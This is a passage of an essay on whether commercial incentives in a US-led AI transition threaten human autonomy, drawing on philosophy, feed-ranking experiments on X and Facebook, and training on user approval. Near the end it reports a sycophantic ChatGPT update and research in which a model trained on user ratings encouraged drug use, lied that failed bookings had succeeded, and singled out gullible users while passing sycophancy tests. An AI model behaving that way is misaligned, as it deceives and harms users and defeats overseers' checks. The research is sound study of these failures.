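# Market incentives in a US-led AI transition and the threat to human reflection and autonomy

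## The argument and the ideas it depends on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The companies closest to building it are American and their main rivals are Chinese, so a lot of writing on AI policy is about which country will be ahead when it arrives. In a US-led transition, American companies and the American government hold the lead and set the terms on which everyone else uses the technology, whereas in a China-led transition Chinese companies and the Chinese state do.

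The usual case for an American lead in AI is that China is a one-party state that censors speech and punishes dissent. If its ruling party had far better AI than anyone else, it could impose its ideology with little to stop it. The United States has elections, courts and a free press, so its mistakes are more likely to be corrected.

People who disagree about much else make versions of this case. The investor Marc Andreessen, writing against AI safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance the "single greatest risk of AI". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that allied countries build quickly while restricting their rivals' access to advanced chips. OpenAI told the Trump administration that American AI should prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI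 race*, which collects these statements, points out that some of the people who describe a race also seek government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns. It adds that China's main AI plan does not mention human-level or superhuman AI. A speaker's interest in a conclusion does not make it false, but it is a reason to examine the argument itself.

In 2025 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, asked whether anyone had written that argument down. The post, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, drew a long discussion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The poster, a citizen of neither China nor the United States, assumed for the sake of argument that a great power could build an AGI that served its national interest. The post asked why a foreigner should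 expect a better life under an American AGI than under a Chinese one.

Several replies gave reasons to prefer that AGI be built in America. One commenter argued that the world would hear less about accidents and reckless decisions in China, where the state controls the media. The same commenter said that people rarely get to choose which country builds AGI, and that the choice they sometimes do face is closer to whether China is three to six months behind America or six to twelve. Another said that America has many more people working on AI safety, and that its politics can change direction every four years, so it might get a few chances to correct itself before the long-term future settles. A commenter who thought a Chinese AGI would share wealth more fairly disagreed, citing decades in which American productivity gains had gone mostly to the very rich. *China won't win the AI race*, a follow-up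 post from June 2026, still described the belief that American labs must "beat" Chinese ones as accepted wisdom in the West. The post questioned that belief on the ground that a party preoccupied with its own power might be quicker to restrain an AI that threatened to escape control.

These complaints about America concern who gets the money and who controls AI. Another possible complaint concerns what American products might do to the people who use them. The American media critic Neil Postman discussed a literary precedent for this worry in the foreword to *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), where he contrasted two novels that readers tend to confuse. George Orwell's *1984* describes a state that rules by pain and conceals the truth, while Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* describes people who have so much pleasure and diversion that they come to love what has disabled them. In Postman's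 reading, Orwell feared that books would be banned, whereas Huxley feared that nobody would need to ban them because nobody would want to read.

The usual case for an American lead rests on the danger Orwell described. Elections and a free press protect people from censorship much better than from a product they enjoy. The parallel with Huxley is limited, because in his novel a world government plans the pleasures and conditions its citizens to accept them, whereas competing companies have no such plan. Each wants people to use its own product more, and any change in what people value is a side effect. Postman was also writing about television, which showed the same programme to everyone who tuned in.

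### Five claims

Carried over to AI, the worry becomes an argument with five parts:

1. Competition rewards AI that raises engagement and spending. A company that lives on advertising, subscriptions or purchases earns more when people stay longer and return more often, and a company that holds back can lose its users to one that doesn't.
2. The resulting products change what people want, in ways those people would not endorse on reflection.
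3. More capable AI strengthens the effect. A system that converses, remembers a user for years and learns what moves that user has more to work with than one that only puts posts in order.
4. An American lead would spread the effect to other countries.
5. Later correction would fail, either because people would no longer want it or because they could no longer bring it about.

The following sections test these claims, starting with social media feeds. The full argument requires all five to be true. Someone who gave each claim a 70 percent chance, supposing the earlier ones true, would give all five about a 17 percent chance. Parts of the argument would matter even if the rest were wrong. If commercial AI distorts what people want but voters and regulators can still correct this, America has a consumer protection problem, possibly a large one. Commercial influence would be comparable to a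 lasting dictatorship only if voters and regulators could not correct it.

One aim of official US policy is to spread American products abroad. Transformer reports that David Sacks, while White House adviser on AI, said that winning the race means "the world runs on the American technology stack". A stack includes chips, software and technical standards, and a country could in principle run its own applications, under its own rules, on American chips. The comment about months of lead also weakens the fourth claim. If American chatbots reach most of the world whether China is three months behind or twelve, a longer lead adds little to their influence.

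### Wanting and wanting to want

The second claim depends on the difference between what people want and what they would approve of wanting, which philosophers discuss under the heading of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes being autonomous as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and "not the product of manipulative or distorting external forces". Autonomy concerns whether people's desires are their own, while freedom concerns whether anything stops people from acting on them. For the five claims, it is useful to define autonomy more narrowly as governing one's life by values one would endorse on reflection, not by influence one would reject if one understood it.

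A person is still scrolling through a social media feed at one in the morning. A recommender system, software that selects and orders what each user sees, keeps supplying posts. The person wants to scroll but wishes they did not want to. Nothing prevents them from putting the phone down. If freedom means only that nothing stops people from doing what they want, this person is free and nothing about their freedom needs explaining.

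Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" provides the vocabulary the argument needs, which course notes from Pomona College explain step by step. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as scroll or sleep. A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt calls a stronger kind a second-order volition, which is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand patients, but doesn't want the craving to lead to any drug-taking, has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. The late-night scroller does have a second-order volition, because they want the desire for sleep to be the one they act on. They keep scrolling instead, so their will is not the will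 they want, and for Frankfurt such a will is not free.

Frankfurt compared addicts who differ only in this upper layer. An unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving. A "wanton" addict never considers whether he wants to act on it. A willing addict is delighted to have the craving, and Frankfurt thought he takes the drug of his own free will, even though the craving would have made him take it anyway. People who scroll until one in the morning differ in the same ways, and a company that records only time spent cannot tell them apart.

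The willing addict is a problem for anyone who bases the second claim on Frankfurt alone. If an AI product gradually turned unwilling users into contented ones, their desires would no longer conflict and, by the test of second-order volitions, there would be no problem. Critics of Frankfurt's model have made a version of this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy explains that manipulation or oppression can taint people's judgments about their desires as easily as the desires themselves. Checking those judgments from a third level raises the same question about that level, and so on without end. Disapproval is also not enough to show that a desire is foreign, because many traits are authentically someone's own even though that person does not approve of them.

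One common repair, used by philosophers such as John Christman and Alfred Mele, is to add conditions on how a person came to have a desire, or on whether the reflection that approved it was itself free of distortion. The phrase "influence one would reject if one understood it" follows the same idea, as does the term "reflective endorsement", which means approval of one's own wants or habits after informed thought, free of pressure. On this test, the contented user counts as autonomous if they would still be content after learning how the product made them so. The test is hard to apply because it is hypothetical. Researchers can observe what users do and ask what they think, but nobody can directly observe what a user would conclude after ideal reflection.

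The second claim is also more modest than it may sound. Most adults have the basic autonomy that makes them responsible for their actions and entitled to run their own lives. The entry's example of the addicted smoker shows that someone can keep this autonomy while lacking control over one activity. The corresponding commercial idea is consumer capture, a firm's hold on a user's attention, attachment or spending that the user would not endorse on reflection. Its extent can range from an hour a day to most of a person's emotional life.

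### Influence without force

A company that wants a customer to keep a subscription could show them how often they used the service and what a competitor charges. This is persuasion, because it gives the customer reasons to weigh. The company could instead threaten to publish the customer's private messages. This is coercion, because the threat makes the consequences of leaving so bad that no reasonable person would leave. Or it could show a crying cartoon mascot when the customer opens the cancellation page. The customer can still cancel without penalty, but the company has tried to keep them by making them feel guilty instead of giving them a reason to stay.

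The mascot is a small case of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who distinguishes manipulation from coercion. Coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves them alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Commercial influence can therefore threaten autonomy even when nobody is forced. A market can keep every existing option and add new ones while the way people come to prefer one of them gets worse.

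Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat it as hidden influence. This definition fits a feed whose ranking rules users cannot see, but it fits the weeping mascot, nagging and peer pressure poorly because they are obvious to the people they influence. Other accounts describe manipulation as trickery that leads people into false beliefs or misplaced emotions, or as pressure too mild to count as coercion. A product could be manipulative under one account but not another, so asking how a feature affects people's decisions is usually more informative than asking whether it counts as manipulation.

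A further difficulty is that engagement optimization can influence people in ways nobody intended. It means choosing content or model behavior to raise measured use, such as clicks, replies, time spent or return visits. An algorithm can try many versions of a notification, keep the ones that bring people back, and vary those again. Nobody needs to know why a version worked. If making people feel guilty brings them back, the algorithm will keep the notifications that do so, even though no designer chose guilt. Some philosophers hold that manipulation needs no intention, and others allow that machines manipulate in a looser sense. For Michael Klenk, the fault is carelessness, because the influencer disregards whether the method shows people any reason to do what the influencer wants. On a strict view that requires intention, the algorithm does not manipulate at all. The second of the five claims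 still stands on that view, because a user who understands an influence can reject it whether or not anyone intended it.

There are serious doubts about how much power companies have over what people want. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith complained that advertising manipulates desire, comparing it to demons that give people a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom undermines anyone's autonomy, and in 1997 Michael Phillips used a large body of evidence to argue that critics vastly overestimate its influence on consumers. These replies should lower our initial estimate of companies' power, but both came before personalized feeds and conversational AI, so they don't settle the third claim.

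Sarah Buss raises a more basic doubt, arguing that manipulated people still make their own choices and that an autonomous person would not necessarily refuse all manipulation, since it is common in courtship. That seems right about courtship, but it is less reassuring about a company, whose only interest in the customer may be the subscription. Her argument does mean, however, that evidence of non-rational influence is not enough to show a loss of autonomy.

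### The charge of paternalism

The most obvious objection to this argument is that it is condescending. People say they enjoy their feeds and chatbots, and critics tell them that their enjoyment is not authentically theirs. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described various sales practices as manipulative, Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the choices of poorer people. She said they had seen decisions they would not have made and inferred that someone must have tricked the buyers. Isaiah Berlin made a related point about politics. According to TheCollector's *Isaiah Berlin’s Two Concepts of Liberty*, he thought that one influential idea of freedom licenses coercion in the name of people's "true" or "rational" selves. Governments do act on such judgments. In the *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* discussion, a commenter who favored America criticized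 Xi Jinping for repeatedly banning entertainment he considered decadent, including video games and boy bands.

Still, judging a choice is different from interfering with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines a paternalistic act as one that interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent and solely for their own good. A scroller who asks for an app that locks the phone at midnight has consented, so the lock is not paternalistic. The entry also distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects the means people choose when those means defeat their own ends, from strong paternalism, which overrides the ends themselves. If a government imposed the lock on everyone, it might be weak paternalism for people who already want to sleep. For people who have thought about it and prefer the feed, it would be strong paternalism, which is much harder to defend.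 Regulating the company instead of its users can still be paternalistic. The entry counts a ban on making cigarettes as paternalistic because its purpose is to protect smokers from a risk they accept.

The reply does not refute the second claim, but it limits the evidence that can support it. The evidence must show that users themselves object to how they spend their evenings, or would object if they knew more, rather than that a critic finds it distasteful.

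### Preferences, lock-in and reflection

A revealed preference is what a person's behavior suggests they want. If someone picks one option when another was equally available, an economist infers that they prefer the one they picked. This method doesn't rely on what people say about themselves, and companies can collect such choices in enormous numbers. But the way options are presented affects what people choose. More employees save for retirement when their employer enrolls them automatically and lets them opt out than when they must opt in, so the same worker can "reveal" opposite preferences under two versions of a form. Similarly, a company that designs the screen on which people choose partly shapes the preferences it infers from their choices.

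A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. It can show regret that a record of clicks leaves out. But people give answers that make them look good, and they can tell an interviewer they would like to spend less time online without having to do it. Neither stated preferences nor those inferred from clicks are the same as reflective endorsement. A gap between what people say and what they click is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the stated preference is the real one.

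Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to change later. The usual fear about China is that a ruling party would bring this about deliberately, by using AI to end all effective opposition. Markets could bring it about without anyone deciding to, if products kept renewing the wants that make them profitable. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, remarked that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and these are technical rather than political. A society with locked-in values would stay in that position, however its members came to agree.

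The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out what it values before taking irreversible steps. Writers who favor an American lead sometimes appeal to it. The forum essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* does so, and predicts that liberal societies would take new ideas more seriously. The proposal needs institutions that permit disagreement, and the United States seems to have an advantage there. It also needs people with the attention and inclination to examine what they want, and a free press does not give them either.

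## Feed ranking on X and Facebook

Social media feeds allow a fairly direct test of the first two claims, that competition rewards engagement and that the resulting products change what people want in ways they would not endorse. Researchers can compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Twitter's feed was chronological until 2016, when the company introduced a ranking algorithm. Much of the research concerns Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and later renamed X. The company has also published more of its ranking formula than its rivals have, so readers can work through an example with real weights.

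### From candidate posts to a finished feed

When someone opens X, its software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the person follows, and others come from strangers, chosen based on the person's recent activity. For each candidate, a model predicts how likely the person is to take each of about sixty actions, such as liking the post, replying, copying its link, muting its author or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and sorts the posts by score. The model derives the probabilities from records of past behavior, but X's staff choose the weights, which therefore reflect the company's idea of a good post.

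JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, describes further adjustments to posts' scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score, and a post from an account the person doesn't follow keeps 75 percent. X then shows the person 35 posts.

Twitter first published its weights in spring 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, said no major platform had done so before. Social Media Today reported weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author would then engage with. *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge, 2026) gives the negative weights from the same period as −74 for feedback such as pressing "not interested" and −369 for reporting a post. The latest weights X has released, from August 2026, are lower for replies.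 Social Media Today lists 5 for a reply, 0.5 for a like, 20 for copying a post's link, −43 for "not interested", and −234 for a report.

The formula applies these weights to the chance that this viewer will like or report a post, not to the likes or reports the post has already received. After the August release, some people misread the weights and divided 234 by 0.5 to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. The higher weight on replies also partly makes up for their rarity.

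Suppose Dana follows a local reporter, an old friend who follows her back, and a senator from the party she opposes. This morning the reporter explained a housing bill, the friend posted a holiday photo, and the senator insulted people who vote as Dana does. If asked, she would say the reporter's post was most worth her time. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the scores use the published weights for the three actions.

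| Post | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score, 2023 weights | Score, August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter's explanation | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.161 | 0.107 |
| Friend's photo | 30% | 2% | 0% | 0.420 | 0.550 |
| Senator's insult | 1% | 8% | 0.5% | 0.715 | 0.190 |

Under the 2023 weights, the senator's insult ranks first. Dana's 1 percent chance of liking it adds only 0.005, but her 8 percent chance of replying angrily adds 1.08. The chance that she presses "not interested" subtracts 0.37, leaving a score of 0.715. The reporter's explanation ranks last because Dana might like it but probably wouldn't reply.

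Under the August 2026 weights, the friend moves to the top, partly because a bonus raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. The senator still ranks above the reporter. X added the bonus in July 2026 to address this kind of problem. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the company knew "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content" and that the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). If Bier's own estimate is right, a company can greatly reduce a harmful effect within weeks once it decides to, and studies of older versions of the feed may overstate the problem today.

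Dana could also lower the senator's post in her feed herself. If she pressed "not interested" often enough to raise that prediction from 0.5 to 1.3 percent, the insult would rank below the reporter's post under either set of weights. This is why Narayanan welcomed the heavy negative weight. But people press such buttons much less often than they like or reply to posts.

He was also glad that the 2023 formula seemed to leave out how long people pause over a post, since they slow down to look at trash they would never share. The 2026 formula includes that time, at 0.004 per second. Taken at face value, a minute's reading adds 0.24, so a long explanation that Dana reads to the end could rank above the insult, as could a video of a car crash.

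### What users said they wanted to see

The example assumes that people react to things they would rather not see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm picked with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and had them install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants read both sets mixed together in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

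Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feeds. It also selected more tweets that were hostile to political opponents. Participants felt worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's selections, by 0.17 standard deviations, which researchers would usually call a small effect. They also reported more of every emotion the survey covered (anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness). The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that pleasant feelings bring people back.

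Participants rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher overall than the chronological tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose lower, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. The algorithm therefore held people's attention with political tweets they said they wanted less, though its other choices seem to have served them a little better than the chronological feed did.

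Milli and colleagues then built a feed from the users' own answers by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's, and it left readers happier. However, it achieved this mainly by dropping tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Ranking by stated preference may therefore show people more of what they already agree with. People might not want to avoid their opponents if they thought about it more, so a feed that gives them everything they say they want could still differ from one they would endorse on reflection.

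The researchers partly fixed this by putting the less hostile tweet first when two tied in a reader's ratings. The resulting feed had much less hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a platform choosing from thousands of tweets might do better.

### Nineteen values

People can dislike a tweet for many reasons that have little to do with their broader values, so Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with those values in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X and measured how much each cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model labeled the values expressed in each post in their feeds.

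For each person, the researchers ranked the 19 values by importance and compared that ranking with two others, one based on how often each value appeared in posts from accounts the person followed and one based on how strongly X's algorithm promoted posts expressing it. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.30 for followed accounts and −0.15 for the algorithm's promotions. People follow accounts that roughly share their values, but the algorithm tends to promote the posts from those accounts that match their values less well.

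The correlation for promotions was −0.23 for Democrats but only −0.04 for Republicans, and it was slightly positive for Republicans when the researchers repeated the study. These results do not show that X works against everyone's values. Across users, the algorithm favored posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and it demoted posts expressing care for others or concern for nature.

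Replies are the suspected cause. Likes and reposts generally matched people's values, but replies matched them poorly, and Democrats' replies went slightly against theirs. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of users' actions on posts, but the algorithm could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that some Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm responds by showing them more, and they argue again. They say that nobody has yet tested this loop causally. The evidence about users' own reactions is also thin, since it covers 961 actions by 149 people, probably including only a few dozen replies.

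Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the result by saying that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That may be true of some Democrats' replies, but people were more likely to like and repost content they agreed with.

Platforms could also let users set how much each value counts in their feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested such controls in experiments with 141 and 250 people. Users built feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds. But Epstein told 404 Media that feeds containing only posts aligned with a person's values would be "a very scary and dark reality".

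### Switching the algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether X's algorithm changes users' opinions. They ran an experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation, randomly assigning American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paying them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

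About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and the rest had been using the ranked feed, X's default. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

Switching it on made people more engaged and moved some of their political views to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked feed were:

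- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Switching the algorithm off changed none of these views by more than about one point, a difference that chance could easily explain. This part of the experiment had about 3,800 people, three times as many as the part that switched the algorithm on, so a small sample does not explain the lack of a clear effect.

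Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts people follow. They compared the posts the same users would see under each setting. The ranked feed had 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations and 27 percent more from political activists. It also had about 20 percent more conservative posts, but only 3 percent more liberal ones. Some people who had just switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists they saw there. Posts from conservative accounts were then 60 percent more common in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts they found through it, and so continues to see their posts.

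This explanation fits the data well, but the experiment did not follow anyone from the chronological feed to the ranked feed and back. The finding that switching off did not reverse the effect comes from comparing different people. Those who switched off had already been using the ranked feed, some perhaps for years, and seven weeks without it did not change their views. People who choose the chronological feed may also be easier to influence. They tend to be older and more educated, and they use X more for news. The result held after the researchers adjusted for such traits, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

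The experiment also found that neither switch changed three outcomes that critics of social media often worry about: which party people identified with, how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other one, and how satisfied they were with their lives. The estimates for party identity and feelings towards the parties were precise enough to rule out large changes. Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift in opinions, while Democrats' views barely moved.

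For the second claim, this is stronger evidence that a commercial feed can change people than that it changes them against their will. People choose to follow activists, and someone who discovers a new account and agrees with it may have no regrets. The researchers measured what people believed about Ukraine and Trump, but not whether they would stand by those beliefs after learning how the feed helped form them. Opinions about current events are also less central to a person than what they want from life. The persistence is the finding most relevant to lasting influence, although seven weeks is a short time.

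### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Earlier and larger experiments had found otherwise. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues, academics working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Engagement fell and people saw quite different political content, but Gauthier and colleagues report no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Other research on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes, even though users saw a lot of political content they agreed with.

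The X experiment is consistent with these results. The Meta experiments only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no effect on X either. If the algorithm influences people mainly through the accounts they follow, an experiment that leaves those accounts in place will miss most of its effect. Research on people who leave a platform gives this idea some support. People who deactivated Facebook in 2018, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed, became less polarized.

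Milli and colleagues point out that ranking also changes what people write, because users learn which posts do well. The Meta experiments could have missed this influence. Someone with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what the algorithm promotes. Changing the feeds of a sample of users cannot measure this effect, because everyone else keeps writing for the ranked feed.

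But the Meta results may also simply mean that Facebook's algorithm had little effect on political views. Politics is a much larger part of X than of most platforms. Gauthier and colleagues say that other platforms need experiments that switch an algorithm on, and until researchers run them, the X result should not be generalized to all social media.

### Whether hostility pays

If unpleasant posts kept people on a site longer, a company that earns its money from advertising would have a reason to leave them up. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* by hiding such posts. According to one of the researchers, writing in ProMarket, 742 people used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube with a browser extension installed for six weeks in the summer of 2022. For a random group of them, the extension hid any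 post or comment that at least two people in ten would probably call rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

People in that group spent about 9 percent less time on Facebook each day, saw fewer advertisements and clicked on fewer of them. The effect was weaker on Twitter and weakest on YouTube. Across all three sites, an index of engagement fell by only 0.054 standard deviations. People made up some of the lost time on other sites, such as Reddit. This matters for the first claim, because if only one company cleaned up its feed, it would lose some of its users' time to competitors. One benefit was that people who saw less toxic material also wrote less of it.

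Some of the lost time could simply mean that there was less to read. Curiosity is probably also part of the explanation, because in a second experiment by the same researchers, with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments. The experiment also measured how unpleasant the posts were by asking people how much money they would want for reading similar posts again. Some toxic posts made people worse off by this measure, though the results were mixed. A post can evidently attract clicks from people who would want extra pay to read more like it.

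Advertisers dislike appearing next to abuse, but a platform can often move the advertisements instead of removing the abuse. According to JOPR, X's software rearranges the ranked posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable content.

There is also evidence that companies can earn money by giving people what they wish they wanted. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a service. They also cite an experiment on Twitter in which moving hostile political posts down the feed did not reduce liking or sharing. In the experiments in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people were more likely to choose recommendations based on what they actually wanted and enjoyed them more. But recommendations based on what they wished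 they wanted left them feeling better off, more willing to pay for the service and more inclined to return.

The commercial incentive is weaker than a simple version of the first claim suggests and depends on how a company makes money. A company that sells advertisements in its feed earns something immediately from every extra minute users spend there, while a subscription service has more reason to care whether customers think next month that their time was well spent.

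### The market or the owner

Musk might want X to promote his politics whether or not that is profitable. If so, the move to the right among X's users in the experiment would be evidence about one owner rather than about markets.

There is good evidence that Musk has interfered with the feed. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reported that in February 2023, when Milli and colleagues collected their tweets, Twitter deployed code that boosted Musk's own posts and let them bypass its filters. According to ADM+S's *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*, the number of times Musk's posts appeared on people's screens rose by 737 percent after the reported change. Fortune (2024) found that, during the 2024 election campaign, Musk's pro-Trump posts reached users' feeds within two sessions.

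The algorithm may, however, have favored conservative posts before Musk bought the company. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found Twitter's first ranking algorithm promoting right-wing content in 2016. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* notes that many conservatives at the time believed Twitter was holding back their posts. Gauthier and colleagues ran their own experiment about a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

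Engagement ranking could also produce the preference without instruction from the owner. Posts in X's ranked feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. If conservative posts draw more reactions on X, a formula that favors posts with more reactions will promote them. Epstein and colleagues found some support for this explanation. The posts that got the most engagement across the platform fitted Republican users' values better than Democrats'.

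The hostility in X's feed is easier to attribute to commercial incentives than the conservative slant is. It follows from a heavy weight on replies, and hiding toxic posts also reduced the time people spent on Facebook, which Musk does not own. The conservative slant could come from engagement, from Musk or from both, and the published code does not settle which. The code assigns weights to actions such as replying and reporting, but the model that predicts those actions has learned from a platform that Musk has shaped. X's vice president of product said that outsiders can now run the ranking software. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* replied that nobody outside X can check whether its servers run the same version.

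If Musk's aims explain most of the slant, the slant is still a danger on the American side, but competition is not its cause. A rule against engagement optimization would do little to restrain an owner who is willing to lose money for political influence.

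## The GPT-4o update and training on user approval

A feed can only rank what people have already posted, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so a company that trains it on users' reactions can change what it writes. If people react well to flattery, this training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that was so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI then explained how its training and testing had gone wrong.

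### From ratings to rewards

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. Its developers then give it good answers to imitate. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these scores combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

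Some of the signals come from a reward model, a second model that predicts people's judgments. In the classic method, paid raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts these scores until the gaps between them fit the raters' choices. Under the usual formula, an answer one point ahead should win about 73 percent of comparisons, and an answer two points ahead about 88 percent. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

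Companies can also train a chatbot on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give its answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this is attractive because the ratings are free, track satisfaction (which is good for business), and help a company adapt its model to individual people. But users are rating answers about their own lives, whereas paid raters usually rate answers to a stranger's question.

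Suppose a man skipped his sister's birthday dinner to watch a football match and asks a chatbot whether he was wrong. A candid answer would say he probably was and suggest calling her, while a flattering one would praise him for protecting his free time. The numbers in this table are invented. The main score measures accuracy and helpfulness, and predicted approval is the chance that the man presses thumbs-up.

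| Answer | Main score | Predicted approval | Total, approval ignored | Total, approval counts 20% | Total, approval counts 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

When approval counts for 20 percent of the total and the main score for 80 percent, the candid answer still scores clearly higher than the flattering one. The flattering answer scores higher once approval counts for more than about 36 percent. If a company made two changes that each moved 20 percent of the total weight to approval, each would look harmless when tested alone, but together they would put the flattering answer ahead.

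Training on user approval uses arithmetic similar to X's ranking formula, except that the scores change the model. If reassurance scores well in thousands of conversations about family quarrels, the model may also reassure people about their business plans.

### Simulated users who rewarded bad advice

Several months before OpenAI's update, Williams and colleagues had tested how badly training on user ratings could go. They had a small version of Meta's Llama 3 talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of answers that encouraged them to give in. In another, users asked for help with a booking but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed.

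The model at first behaved well in both settings, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and violence and telling people that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2 percent of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users such encouragement and everyone else ordinary advice. It told them apart by their background descriptions, which hinted that some were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist. The result did not depend on those particular hints.

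Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. Adding standard safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of it. The researchers also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

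Williams and colleagues wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, so their results show what training can do if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many real people do. The models are also old and small. Still, the 2 percent result is relevant to the third of the five claims, that more capable AI strengthens the effect, because a chatbot that remembers its users has more information about which users will reward which answers. It also suggests that average ratings can look fine while a small group gets much worse advice.

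### The April 2025 update

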